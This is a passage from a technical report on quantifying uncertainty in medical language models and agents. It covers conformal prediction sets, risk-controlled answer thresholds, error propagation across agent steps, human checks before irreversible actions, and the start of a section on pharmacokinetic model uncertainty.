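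Mild prompts seem to cause little needless deferral. With the safety prompt, accuracy on MedQA and AfriMed-QA questions that still included the right answer fell by an average of one point for four of the five models. Grok 3, which had the largest drop in unwarranted answers, lost noticeably more. On the HealthBench conversations with enough information, the models asked for clarification or escalated 3.5% of the time under both prompts. However, the models still answered about half of the unanswerable exam questions, and a threshold strict enough to stop most of those answers would probably withhold more good ones.

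Yang and Wu warn that inappropriate deferrals could delay care and add to clinicians' workload. They could not count these deferrals because their data have no labels for when a deferral is appropriate. A hospital can estimate how often they occur by storing each answer the system withholds and comparing it with the clinician's eventual decision. If the two agree in nearly all deferred cases of one kind, such as routine dose checks in patients with normal kidneys, the threshold for answering those cases is probably too high.

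## How to set a threshold that keeps errors below a stated rate

Chow's rule gives the right threshold only if the confidence scores are calibrated, and many language models are overconfident. A developer can instead choose the threshold from results on a calibration set of labelled cases. Two procedures do this with a statistical guarantee and without needing calibrated scores. Split conformal prediction returns a set of answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate. Risk control finds a confidence threshold that keeps the selective error rate below a target.

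### Split conformal prediction

The procedure has three steps:

1. For each of n calibration cases, compute the score s = 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gave to the right answer. A high score means that the model thought the right answer unlikely.
2. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the k-th smallest as the threshold q, where k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ and α is the acceptable rate of misses. The brackets mean rounding up.
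3. For a new case, return every answer whose own score, 1 − p, is at most q.

With n = 99 and α = 0.1, k is 90. If the new case comes from the same source as the 99 calibration cases, the score of its right answer is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the set contains the right answer. The argument works for any model, but a poor model produces larger sets. With fewer than nine calibration cases, k is larger than n, and the set must include every possible answer to meet a 90% target.

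The probability p can also come from repeated samples: Testoni and Calixto use the share of samples that choose the option.

Suppose q is 0.93, so the set includes every diagnosis with a probability of at least 0.07. For a patient with crushing chest pain, the model gives 0.88 to a heart attack and less than 0.05 to any other diagnosis, so the set contains only a heart attack. For a patient with tiredness and weight loss, it gives 0.22 to depression, 0.18 to an overactive thyroid, 0.15 to diabetes, 0.12 to bowel cancer, 0.10 to coeliac disease, 0.08 to tuberculosis and 0.07 to adrenal failure. The set contains all seven, which satisfies the guarantee but gives the clinician little help, because they probably had these diseases in mind already and still have to order tests to tell them apart. The rule would also leave out a disease with a probability of 0.06, however dangerous it was.

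### Large sets

In papers on conformal prediction, "coverage" means the share of prediction sets that contain the right answer. This report calls that share the "containment rate" because it already uses "coverage" for the share of cases a system answers.

*Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (Mariya, 2026) tested two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and the Arabic-focused Jais-adapted-7B, on 2,816 English and 4,927 Arabic exam questions. The raw probabilities were badly overconfident, with calibration errors of 0.24 to 0.49, but the containment rate was within 0.6 percentage points of its target in all 24 settings. The table gives results for a 90% target after recalibration. The last column is calculated from Mariya's other figures.

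| Model and language | Accuracy | Average share of options in the set | Sets with every option | Containment rate of the other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, English | 56% | 63% | 25% | 87% |
| Qwen, Arabic | 43% | 78% | 40% | 84% |
| Jais, English | 37% | 86% | 55% | 78% |
| Jais, Arabic | 31% | 89% | 67% | 70% |

Sets chosen at random would need to include 90% of the options to meet the 90% target, so the sets from Jais were barely better than chance. A set with every option always contains the right answer, so it raises average coverage without ruling anything out. When a Jais set for an Arabic question excluded an option, it contained the right answer only 70% of the time, below the nominal 90%.

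Other models may do better on this point. In *Conformal Prediction with Large Language Models for Multi-Choice Question Answering* (2023), even sets with a single answer contained the correct one close to 90% of the time in most subjects. A developer should therefore report the containment rate separately for each set size. The problem also occurs outside language models. *Quantifying central canal stenosis prediction uncertainty in SpineNet with conformal prediction* examined a model that grades narrowing of the spinal canal on scans, and one version of the method reached 100% containment by always returning all four grades.

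Set size can still serve as a warning sign. Machcha and colleagues calibrated on 30% of their medical exam questions, tested on the other 70% with a 90% target, and found that larger sets generally went with lower accuracy. In some conditions, however, GPT-4.1's accuracy and set size rose together. Sets grew much more when the researchers added an option to abstain than when they removed the most informative clue. Some of that growth may occur simply because the extra option can itself join the set. The small effect of removing the clue is more worrying for clinical use, since a model that lacks a vital fact ought to become much less certain.

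### Risk control for single answers

A system that works without a clinician has to give one answer, so the useful guarantee is a limit on how often that answer is wrong. Risk control provides one as follows:

1. Run the system on the calibration cases and record each answer's confidence score and whether it was right.
2. For a candidate threshold, count the cases it accepts, n, and the errors among them, e.
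3. Compute an upper confidence bound on the true selective error rate at that threshold.
4. Choose the most permissive threshold whose bound is no higher than the target. If none qualifies, the system should not answer on its own.

The usual bound for right-or-wrong answers is the Clopper–Pearson bound. At 95% confidence, it is the error rate r for which

P(e or fewer errors in n cases, if the true rate is r) = 0.05.

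Suppose the target error rate is 2% and a threshold accepts 400 calibration cases. With three errors, the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound on the error rate is about 1.9%, so the threshold passes. With four errors, the bound is about 2.3%, so the threshold fails, although the observed error rate is only 1%. If the true rate were 2%, three or fewer errors would occur about 4% of the time, but four or fewer would occur about 10% of the time, which is too often to rule out a 2% rate with 95% confidence.

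Even with no errors, meeting a 2% target takes 149 accepted cases, and a 1% target takes 299. Hoeffding's bound, e/n + √(ln(1/δ)/2n), where δ is the acceptable chance that the bound is wrong, is simpler and also works for answers with partial credit. But with n = 400 and δ = 0.05, it adds 6.1 percentage points to the observed error rate, which is too much to meet a 2% target even with no errors.

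### Trying many thresholds

The 95% confidence applies to one threshold chosen in advance. Suppose a developer tries 20 thresholds on the same data and the true error rate at each is just above 2%. Each has about a 4% chance of passing by luck. If the tests were independent, the chance that at least one passes would be about 57%. Because the thresholds share many cases, the actual chance would be lower, but it could still be well above 5%.

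The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the acceptable chance of a mistake among the thresholds. With 20 thresholds, each has to pass at 0.05/20 = 0.0025, and the number of errors allowed in 400 cases falls from three to zero. *I-CALM* (2026) applies this correction to a fixed grid of 101 thresholds.

Fixed-sequence testing avoids that loss. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, starts with the strictest threshold, moves to looser ones, tests each at the full confidence level, and stops at the first failure. The procedure can certify a threshold whose true error rate exceeds the target only if the first such threshold in the sequence passes, which happens at most 5% of the time. However, the strictest thresholds accept the fewest cases, so the first test may have too little data to pass. With a 2% target, a sequence that starts at a threshold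 with 100 accepted cases fails immediately, even if all 100 answers are right. The developer should therefore start at a threshold that accepts enough cases, and choose it without looking at which answers were right.

A third option is to pick a threshold on one half of the calibration set and test only that threshold on the other half.

### A test of the confidence-interval method

In *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (July 2026), Dong and Shinnou applied risk control to seven open models on two sets of general questions. They used semantic entropy over ten samples as the uncertainty score and repeated the random split into calibration and test questions 100 times. The table shows three of the models on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, with the Clopper–Pearson bound. Error rates are averages over the splits in which the method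 found a threshold.

| Model | Error rate if it answers everything | Target | Selective error rate | Coverage | Splits with no threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 16.8% | 5% | 4.4% | 66% | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 16.8% | 10% | 9.2% | 87% | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.1% | 5% | 4.1% | 39% | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.1% | 10% | 9.0% | 61% | 0 |
| Vicuna-13B | 34.7% | 5% | 5.5% | 4% | 86 |
| Vicuna-13B | 34.7% | 10% | 7.1% | 13% | 0 |

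For the two better models, the method kept the average error rate below the target while still letting them answer a useful share of the questions. Hoeffding's bound was often too loose. On TriviaQA, which has free-text answers, using this bound for six of the seven models gave no threshold for a 5% target in any of the 100 splits.

Under the guarantee, the method will rarely certify a bad threshold, but every split that produces no threshold counts as a success. This weakness is visible with Vicuna-13B, where the average error rate was above the target in the 14 splits that did produce a threshold. When a threshold passes on only a few of many attempts, it may have passed by luck. A developer who keeps collecting new calibration data until a threshold passes has the same problem.

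The experiments also don't quite follow the theory. Dong and Shinnou prove their guarantee with a Bonferroni correction over a fixed grid, but in the experiments they drop the correction and cite fixed-sequence testing instead. Their published algorithm checks every observed score and does not stop at the first failure, so neither argument applies to it. The low average error rates suggest that the method works on these questions, but a hospital that wants the guarantee should restore the correction or stop at the first failure.

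A short calculation can show beforehand whether a target is realistic. If a model is wrong on a share μ of all cases and the target is α, Kotte shows that any method must withhold at least

(μ − α) / (1 − α)

of the cases. For Llama-3.1-8B and a 5% target, that is 23%. The method actually withheld 61%, mainly because semantic entropy ranks right and wrong answers imperfectly. A better confidence score could close part of that gap, but no score could get below 23%.

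### When future cases differ from the calibration set

Both guarantees require exchangeability, meaning that calibration cases and future cases could be swapped without changing the probabilities. In practice, the mix of patients, the note style, the prompt and the model all have to stay the same. A threshold fitted on exam questions has no guarantee on a hospital ward, and one fitted last year may lose its guarantee when a treatment guideline changes.

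A threshold set on one dataset can fail badly on another. Kotte transferred thresholds between general datasets on which the model's overall error rate exceeded the target, and the selective error rate was too high in 14 of 16 transfers. A method that adjusts the threshold after each answer failed in the same 14, although it helped when the data changed gradually. Such a method also needs prompt feedback on whether each answer was right, and a diagnosis may take weeks to confirm.

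Smaller differences between calibration and test questions may matter too. Testoni and Calixto measured a containment rate of 85.5% for Llama-3.1-70B against a 90% target. They had 320 calibration questions for each of six specialties and about 870 test questions, so chance would rarely produce such a shortfall if the two groups of questions were exchangeable. Two other models reached 90.1% and 93.8% on the same questions, so an average across models would have hidden the problem.

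If the mix of patients has changed in a known way, the developer can weight the calibration cases to match the new mix. Suppose 10% of the calibration patients are on dialysis, compared with 30% at a new hospital. Each dialysis case then gets a weight of 0.30/0.10 = 3 and every other case a weight of 0.70/0.90 = 0.78, and the conformal threshold becomes a weighted quantile of the scores. Weighting makes the estimate less precise, so 400 cases with these weights give about the same precision as 277 unweighted ones. It also assumes that the model is as reliable for dialysis patients at the new hospital as for those at the old one. It can't correct for a new drug, a changed guideline or a kind of patient missing from the calibration set. Detecting such changes after launch requires monitoring.

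### An average over calibration sets and patients

The standard conformal guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets that a hospital might have collected, but a hospital usually collects only one. Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, tested how much this matters for a model that classifies images of colon tissue. With ten calibration images and a 90% target, 19% of the calibrations gave a containment rate below 85%. With 200 images, none did.

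The first figure is close to what theory predicts. With n = 10, the threshold is the largest of the ten scores. The containment rate falls below 85% if all ten scores are in the lowest 85% of the distribution, which has a probability of 0.85¹⁰, or about 20%. With 99 cases, the containment rate still has a standard deviation of about three percentage points across calibration sets. Risk control already allows for an unlucky calibration set, because its confidence bound has to hold for 95% of calibration sets.

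Neither procedure guarantees the stated error rate within each group of patients because, as with calibration, a low overall error rate can hide a high one in a subgroup. If all three errors in the 400 accepted cases were among 20 dialysis patients, the error rate for that group would be 15%.

Lazem and Teahan (2026), in *Do We Need the Largest LLMs for Every Clinical Decision?*, used compressed language models to accept or reject findings extracted from real patient cases. They set a threshold to keep disagreement with the full-size model below 5%. Overall disagreement met this target for all 11 models, but it was 17.4% among the findings that the compressed OpenBioLLM-70B rejected. These figures measure disagreement with another model rather than clinical error, so they exclude mistakes that both versions made.

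Lazem and Teahan removed the violations by calibrating a separate threshold for accepted and rejected findings, an approach called group-wise or Mondrian calibration. For three of the models, no threshold for rejected findings met the target, so every rejection went to the full-size model. Two of the three had too few rejections to certify a threshold, and the third disagreed with the full-size model too often.

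Group-wise calibration needs enough data in every group. A 2% target for dialysis patients takes at least 149 accepted dialysis cases. The system also has to know a new patient's group before it answers, which is easy for age or dialysis but impossible for the disease it is trying to diagnose. Making the groups narrower does not eventually give a guarantee for each patient. Without strong assumptions about the data, an exact guarantee for each patient requires prediction sets too large to be useful (Cherian, Gibbs and Candès, 2024, *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*).

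### Free text

Both procedures need every calibration answer labelled right or wrong, so free-text answers must first be marked. The guarantee then limits only what the marking rule counts as an error. On TriviaQA, Dong and Shinnou counted an answer as right if its sentence similarity to the reference was at least 0.6. A rule like that might well accept "500 mg every 24 hours" when the right dose is 500 mg every 12 hours. A system could then meet a 2% error target under the rule but give wrong doses far more often.

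Conformal sets for free text are also limited by what the model writes. The developer usually samples several answers, groups them by meaning and returns some of the groups, so the set can't contain an answer that was never sampled. If the right answer appears among the samples for only 40% of questions, no threshold can produce sets that contain it for 90%. In Azizi (2026), *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation*, the average containment rate over 30 combinations of model and dataset was 65%. It rose to 74% when the method kept only questions for which it predicted, from the question alone, that the right answer was likely to appear among the samples.

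A discharge letter or an explanation for a patient makes many claims, some right and some wrong. Claim-by-claim filtering, which Mohri and Hashimoto introduced, keeps the claims that pass a threshold and deletes the rest:

1. A language model splits each calibration answer into separate claims, and annotators mark each one true or false.
2. A scoring method gives every claim a confidence score.
3. For each answer, the developer finds the lowest threshold that removes every false claim. If the claims score 0.9 (true), 0.7 (false) and 0.6 (true), the threshold has to be just above 0.7, which also removes the true claim at 0.6.
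4. The final threshold is the k-th smallest of these, with the same k as before.

With α = 0.1, at least 90% of the filtered answers should contain no false claim, but filtering can delete much of the text. When Cherian and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-Turbo how often people need a shingles vaccine, filtering at 90% removed nearly the whole answer. On their medical questions, the original scoring method kept an average of 24% of the claims, and a score trained for the purpose kept 39%.

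They also let the guarantee vary between questions so that most answers kept at least 70% of their claims. The vaccine answer then kept almost all of its claims, with a 63% probability that none were false. Reporting that probability is more honest than giving an unfiltered answer with no number, but few clinicians would give a patient a leaflet with a 37% chance of containing an error.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, tested filtering on biographies, mathematics problems and general questions, with reference texts for the models to consult. At strict levels, many answers became empty or uninformative, and the usual measure counts an empty answer as factual. They therefore recommend also reporting how many answers keep at least one claim, and whether the remaining text is enough to answer the question. The guarantee also failed when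 the questions changed or distracting material was present. Compact models that check whether the reference text supports a claim did as well as large language models or better, with less than a hundredth of the computing, which is encouraging for hospitals with small budgets.

The guarantee covers only the claims that remain, and deleting a true claim can make an answer dangerous. If a filter keeps "take 1 g every 12 hours" but removes "halve the dose if your kidneys are failing", every remaining claim may be true in general, but a patient with kidney failure would take twice the right dose.

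## How uncertainty builds up when an agent works in many steps

An agent is a language model that works in several steps and uses tools such as databases and calculators. Each step builds on the results of earlier ones, so a single mistake can make the final recommendation wrong. A confidence score computed from the final text alone often does not reflect such a mistake.

### A medication review, step by step

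In an invented case, an agent reviews the medicines of an 80-year-old man who weighs 60 kg and takes a drug that leaves the body through the kidneys. Its dose should be halved if the patient's creatinine clearance, an estimate of how fast the kidneys filter the blood, is below 30 mL/min. The man's record contains two blood creatinine results, 1.0 mg/dL from last year and 2.0 mg/dL from last week, and the agent uses the one from last year.

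| Step | What can be uncertain | Would a score on the final text show it? |
|---|---|---|
| Read the record | Which result is current, and whether the list of medicines is complete | Rarely, because the text states the chosen value as a fact |
| Retrieve a guideline | Whether it is up to date and applies to this patient | Only if the model knows a conflicting rule |
| Check interactions | Whether the database covers every drug, including those bought without a prescription | No, if the search finds nothing |
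| Call the dose calculator | Whether the inputs and units are right | No, because the calculator returns a single number |
| Write the recommendation | Whether the text matches the earlier results | Often, because repeated samples may differ |

The calculator correctly applies a standard formula for men, (140 − age) × weight / (72 × creatinine), to whichever creatinine result it is given. With last year's result it gives 50 mL/min, so the agent recommends the full dose. With last week's result it would have given 25 mL/min, and the agent would have recommended half the dose.

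If a developer samples the final recommendation ten times from the same transcript, all ten samples will probably give the full dose, and the semantic entropy will be zero. Sampling answers after a single reasoning trace has the same problem. Running the whole review ten times might expose the error, if some runs picked the newer result, but it would take ten times as much compute.

### Multiplying the steps

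A real review could easily take eight steps. If each step is right 97% of the time, errors are independent, and any error spoils the result, the whole run is right about 78% of the time (0.97⁸ ≈ 0.78).

Real errors are not independent, because the steps share a model, a patient record and the text written so far. For two steps with accuracies p₁ and p₂ and a correlation ρ between their outcomes,

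P(both right) = p₁p₂ + ρ·√(p₁(1 − p₁))·√(p₂(1 − p₂)).

Calibrated confidence scores for each step don't determine how often a whole run succeeds, because the steps may depend on each other. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) illustrate this with a coin toss in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*. Two steps depend on the same toss and each is right half the time, so a confidence score of 50% is perfectly calibrated for each. Multiplying the scores gives 25%, but the run succeeds 50% of the time if both steps are right on heads, and never if one is right on heads and the other on tails.

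For the eight-step review, the true chance of an error-free run could be anywhere from 76%, if no two errors ever fall in the same run, to 97%, if errors always occur together. Multiplying the step accuracies gives 78%, so at this accuracy, dependence between errors can make the product much too low but only slightly too high. If the product is much too high, there must be another cause, such as overconfidence in the individual steps. If each step is really right 90% of the time, the product falls to 43%.

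Lin and colleagues measured both effects. In ALFWorld, a simulated household game, a built-in planner shows whether each action takes the agent further from its goal. After 20 steps, the product of the average step accuracies was 0.49, but 62% of runs were still free of errors. In a separate test, models answered chains of four unrelated questions and stated their confidence in each answer. The calibration error was 0.16 to 0.20 for single answers and 0.36 to 0.53 for the product of the confidences over a chain. In the one condition where errors were measurably correlated, overconfidence in the single answers shifted the product by 0.47, while the correlation shifted it by only 0.05. A developer who wants to multiply step scores should therefore recalibrate them first.

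The product also doesn't account for recovery from errors. The medical agent presented in *Meissa* (2026) recovered in ten of the 14 cases with a recoverable tool error. Unlike a crashed tool, however, an outdated creatinine result is not easy to notice.

Multiplying confidence scores across steps can produce a useful ranking of cases even if the products are poor estimates of the error rate. *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication with human-in-the-loop evidence-calibrated selection* (2026) describes a system in which a language model works out when a cancer patient moved from one line of treatment to the next. The system multiplies the confidence scores of all the model's calls for a patient as if they were independent, then ranks patients so that clinicians can review the least certain histories.

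### Confidence after an early mistake

Once the agent has misread the creatinine and written "creatinine 1.0" in its notes, the guideline search returns the section on normal dosing, the calculator returns 50 mL/min, and the agent bases its recommendation on both. Each result looks like further support for the dose, but they all depend on the same misreading.

In ALFWorld, a Qwen3.5-9B agent made its first error, on average, about a third of the way through the run. It stated an average confidence of 86% in the wrong action, and only 10% of those runs still succeeded. Lin and colleagues also asked agents at every step how likely the whole run was to succeed. The table shows the average stated probability minus the actual success rate, in percentage points. HotpotQA is a set of questions that require facts from several documents.

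| Agent and task | Early steps | Late steps |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, HotpotQA | −10 | +29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, HotpotQA | +25 | +61 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, ALFWorld | −12 | +42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ALFWorld | +30 | +83 |

All four agents were most overconfident late in the run, though the late figure for Gemini rests on only 13 observations. This is partly because successful runs tend to finish early, so the late steps come mostly from runs in trouble. But the agents also did not lower their confidence estimates nearly enough in those runs. In ALFWorld, the number of steps taken predicted failure better than the agent's own estimate did. For Llama-3.1-8B, the estimate had an AUROC of 0.29, which means that failing runs tended to get higher confidence than successful ones.

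Calibration error averaged over all steps can hide overconfidence in the late steps. For Qwen2.5-32B, recalibrating the estimates from all steps together reduced the overall calibration error from 0.125 to 0.028 but left the overconfidence in late steps almost unchanged. Testers should therefore report calibration separately for early and late steps.

### A framework for whole runs

In February 2026, Oh, Park and colleagues released the first version of *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents*, which gives a general definition of an agent's uncertainty. A run begins with a request. At each turn the agent takes an action, such as a database query, and receives an observation, such as the query result. If entropy is the measure of uncertainty U, the total for a run is

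U(run) = U(request) + Σᵢ [U(actionᵢ | history) + U(observationᵢ | actionᵢ, state)].

For the medication review, the request term covers what "review his medicines" means, the action terms cover choices such as which result to use, and the observation terms cover what the record and the tools return. Most earlier methods measure only the action terms. The observation terms are harder to measure because observations come from people and software whose output probabilities the agent does not know. When Oh and colleagues used the agent's model to estimate how predictable a simulated user's messages were, its estimates differed markedly from those of the model that wrote the messages.

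The total entropy across an agent's steps is not a probability of failure. If an agent is equally likely to look up allergies or kidney function first, that choice adds ln 2, or about 0.69, to the total without adding any risk. Oh and colleagues list interpreting such uncertainty as an open problem, since high uncertainty at a step can mean either that the agent lacks knowledge or that several actions would be fine.

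The study also tested existing uncertainty scores on customer-service tasks with GPT-4.1 and Kimi-K2.5. It averaged token probabilities, token entropy or stated confidence over each run and used the average to predict whether the run would succeed. AUROC ranged from 0.47 to 0.69, often close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. In one of the two task areas, uncertainty fell more steeply towards the end of failed runs than towards the end of successful ones. The study was small, with 114 tasks per area and one run of each. Kimi-K2.5 failed only about four tasks in one area, so its AUROC there is unreliable.

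In its discussion of healthcare, the paper proposes that an agent work alone while its accumulated uncertainty is low and call in a clinician when it is high. The paper does not test this proposal in a clinical experiment, and uncertainty scores as weak as those in the customer-service tests would miss many failing runs. Progress will also require better test data, because only four of the 44 agent benchmarks that Oh and colleagues surveyed label every turn as right or wrong.

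### Carrying uncertainty forward

Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2024) proposed *SAUP*, short for Situation Awareness Uncertainty Propagation, which combines the uncertainty of all N steps in a run:

U(run) = √[(1/N) · Σᵢ (Wᵢ·Uᵢ)²]

Uᵢ is the uncertainty of step i, which can come from any single-answer score. Wᵢ is a weight meant to be higher when the agent seems to be off course. To set Wᵢ, a language model measures how far the run has drifted from the question and how poorly each observation fits the action that produced it. A statistical model then uses these distances to classify the agent as on track, somewhat off track or far off track.

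Squaring gives a very uncertain step more influence on the result. With equal weights, four steps with an uncertainty of 0.1 and one with 0.9 have an ordinary average of 0.26, while the formula gives 0.41.

Zhao and colleagues tested SAUP on general questions that agents answered using web or Wikipedia searches. The table gives AUROC for the best score that used only the final step, the formula with equal weights, and the full method.

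| Questions | Model | Final step only | Equal weights | SAUP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Llama 3 70B | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| HotpotQA | GPT-4o | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| MMLU | Llama 3 70B | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| MMLU | GPT-4o | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| StrategyQA | Llama 3 70B | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| StrategyQA | GPT-4o | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.81 |

SAUP helped a lot on StrategyQA, a set of 229 yes-or-no questions that need several unstated reasoning steps. With GPT-4o, it made little difference on the other two sets. SAUP's weights also depend on training runs that people must label by hand.

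SAUP would probably miss the misread creatinine. The agent was confident when it chose the value, so Uᵢ is close to zero, and multiplying it by a large weight still gives a small number. SAUP also averages over N, so 20 equally uncertain steps get the same score as five, although 20 steps offer more chances for an error.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PropUQ-MAS*, instead estimate the probability that each output is wrong, including errors inherited from earlier outputs:

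r = 1 − (1 − u) · Πₚ (1 − αₚ·rₚ)

Here u is the chance that the step makes an error of its own, rₚ is the chance that an earlier output p is wrong, and αₚ is the chance that the step accepts p when p is wrong. If each step uses only the previous step's output and always accepts it, the formula reduces to the simple product, so eight steps with a 3% error rate again give a 22% chance of failure. A step that checks its inputs has a lower α and can lower the risk.

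The formula treats inherited errors as independent, so it can count the same error twice. Suppose the agent has a 10% chance of having misread the creatinine, and both the guideline search and the interaction check rely on that value. If no other errors are possible, each result has a 10% chance of being wrong. For a later step that uses both results, the formula gives a risk of 1 − 0.9² = 19%, but the true risk is still 10%.

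Despite this, the method was better at ranking right answers above wrong ones in most tests. On MedQA exam questions, with four Qwen3-8B agents working in sequence, AUROC rose from 0.75 to 0.84 for token probability and from 0.60 to 0.79 for stated confidence. With Gemma-3-12B, it rose by only 0.03 to 0.05. The model itself estimates α, so a model that overlooks an error may also overstate how critically it read the input.

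### Precise numbers from wrong inputs

A calculator's output looks just as precise when its inputs are wrong. *MedOpenClaw and MedFlowBench* (2026) describes an imaging agent that drew rough boxes on a screen, converted them into scan coordinates and reported tumour diameters to the millimetre. In another case, the agent discarded a nearly correct outline of a lung lesion, marked the wrong point by hand and got a new outline that seemed to confirm that point.

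One remedy is to run the calculator on every plausible input. In the medication review, creatinine values of 1.0 and 2.0 give clearances of 50 and 25 mL/min, which fall on either side of the dosing limit of 30, so the agent must find out which value is current. If both clearances had been above 30, the uncertainty would not have affected the dose. The tool's output should also include the date, unit and source of each input, so that ordinary software can reject an old result when a newer one exists. Agents that fit drug models face further uncertainty from the choice of model.

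Some tools can report their own uncertainty, but an agent may not use it well. *Bayesian uncertainty estimation improves clinical decision making in medical AI agents* (2026) tested this in a simulation where an agent received findings from an image classifier. The agent underused the uncertainty when it got raw numbers. When it got a yes-or-no flag instead, it ordered extra checks, such as a second reading by a radiologist, only for unreliable findings. The flag only helps when the tool's own score detects the problem, and a dose calculator, for example, cannot detect that a valid creatinine value is a year old.

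### Repeat tests and second sources

An agent can also reduce uncertainty during a run. Oh and colleagues propose lowering the uncertainty estimate by the information gained when the agent looks something up or asks the user a question, and raising it when the agent only thinks, changes a database or gives a final answer. They sketch how a developer could build this but do not test it.

Suppose there is a 90% chance that a creatinine result reflects the patient's current kidney function. The agent can request a repeat test that would agree with the first result 95% of the time if that result is right and 10% of the time if it is wrong. Agreement raises the probability from 90% to 99%, and disagreement lowers it to 33%. Averaged over both outcomes, the entropy falls from 0.33 to 0.14 nats, but after a disagreement it rises to 0.64. This rise is a useful signal that the agent should stop and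 find out which result is right, and a method that lowered the uncertainty after every test would miss it.

The second source has to be independent. If a clinic letter copied its creatinine value from the same record, the two values will match whether they are right or wrong, so the probability stays at 90%.

### Agreement among agents

Some systems have several agents check one another's work. Suppose three agents answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether to reduce a dose. Both answers are equally likely beforehand, and each agent is right 80% of the time whichever answer is correct. If the agents' errors are independent, a unanimous answer is right 98% of the time. If the agents always make the same errors, it is right only 80% of the time. If they give a shared answer in half of cases and independent answers in the rest, a unanimous answer is right 86% of the time.

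Agents built on the same model are likely to share errors because they have the same training. Communication makes this worse because one agent's confident message can change the others' answers. Lin and colleagues describe a method that estimates whether each agent would have voted differently without seeing the others' messages, and discounts the votes that would have changed. A simpler precaution is to collect each agent's answer before it sees the others' answers. That prevents copying, but not errors from shared training or from the same misread record. A check by a different kind of system, such as a rule that compares the dates of laboratory results, provides stronger evidence.

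### Calibration over whole clinical runs

There is little evidence on whether confidence scores are calibrated over whole runs of clinical agents. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) develops a method for agents in general that computes confidence from the entire run instead of the last action. The closest clinical study from 2026 is *Trajectory-Derived Confidence for Reliable, Resource-Aware Clinical Text-to-SQL Agents*, by Song, Ward and colleagues. Their agents answered questions about intensive-care patients by writing database queries, reading the results and revising the queries. No published study appears to measure calibration over runs that end in a treatment recommendation.

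Song and colleagues trained two small classifiers on transcripts of past runs, including the agent's reasoning, its queries and the results. One estimates whether the database can answer the question, and the other estimates whether the agent's answer is right. Recalibration reduced the calibration error from 0.25 to between 0.03 and 0.07 on about 2,100 new questions.

GPT-4o originally answered 84% of the questions and got 54% of those right. With a confidence threshold of 0.5, it answered 55% of the questions and got 69% of those right. Only three answers met a threshold of 0.9, which is appropriate when a wrong answer does nine times as much harm as a right answer does good. The confidence scores showed that the agent was not accurate enough for high-stakes use, and using them to filter its answers did not solve this.

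The agents used older models and a single database, and another language model judged most of the answers that did not exactly match the reference. The classifiers also worked best on agents that failed in obvious ways, such as by making a string of query errors. AUROC for judging answers was 0.92 for two weak agents and 0.76 for GPT-4o. A misread creatinine result is already less obvious than a string of query errors, and Song and colleagues warn that the signal may fade as agents improve and their failures become harder to spot.

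### Checks before an action that cannot be undone

Where a check belongs depends on the consequences of an error as well as its probability. Lin and colleagues use the intervention advantage, which is the expected benefit of stepping in now minus the expected benefit of letting the agent continue. Suppose a run has a 10% chance of being wrong, and a pharmacist's check catches 90% of errors but adds one unit of burden, measured on the same scale as harm. If the agent is about to save a draft that someone will review anyway, an error might cause two units of harm, so the check would prevent an average of 0.18 units, less than the burden it adds. If the agent is about to send a prescription, an error might cause 50 units of harm, and the check would prevent an average of 4.5.

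Song and colleagues placed checks before the run, after each step and before the agent delivered its answer. The check before delivery produced nearly all the improvement in reliability, while stopping early mainly saved computation. However, their agents could only read the database. If an agent can change a prescription halfway through a run, a check on the final text comes too late, so the software should block the change until a person approves it.

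An early check is also worthwhile if many later steps depend on the result and the check takes little effort. In the medication review, that means confirming the creatinine value before the agent searches for a guideline. But adding more checks also stops more sound runs. If each of eight checks wrongly stops 2% of sound runs, and the false alarms are independent, together they stop about 15%.

The agent's own confidence is a poor trigger for the last check, because the agents in Lin and colleagues' tests were most overconfident late in the run. The diagnostic agent in *MedTRACE* (2026) hands the case to a person if its confidence is too low, if the evidence conflicts too much or if it reaches its step limit. Its confidence also depends on how much of the relevant evidence it has gathered.

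The person who approves the action needs to see the inputs as well as the recommendation. A pharmacist who sees only "continue full dose, creatinine clearance 50 mL/min" has no reason to object, but can stop the prescription if they also see that the clearance was calculated from a year-old creatinine result and that last week's result was twice as high.

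## Uncertainty when language models help develop drugs

Pharmacologists had methods for stating the uncertainty of a drug model long before language models existed. These methods still work when a language-model agent builds the drug model, but they assume that the agent made the right choices in building it.

### What a fitted model reports

A population pharmacokinetic model starts with a structure, a set of equations for how a drug enters, moves through and leaves the body. A one-compartment model treats the body as a single well-mixed volume. A two-compartment model adds a second volume for tissues that take up the drug and release it slowly. Software such as NONMEM or Monolix then estimates the model's parameters from blood samples. One of these is clearance, the volume of blood that the body clears of the drug each hour. It determines the patient's exposure, the area under the curve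 of concentration over time:

exposure = dose / clearance

A dose of 500 mg and a clearance of 5 L/h give an exposure of 100 mg·h/L, if all the drug reaches the blood.

The standard error of a parameter measures how much the estimate would vary if researchers repeated the study with new patients. Variation between patients is a separate quantity, usually given as a standard deviation on a log scale. A larger study would reduce the standard error but not the variation between patients. *PKGPT* (Kwack, Kong and colleagues, 2026) reports a human expert's estimate of typical clearance for the blood thinner warfarin, 0.135 L/h with a standard error of 4.8%. The log-scale standard deviation between patients was 0.25, so individual clearances commonly lay about 25% above or below the typical value.

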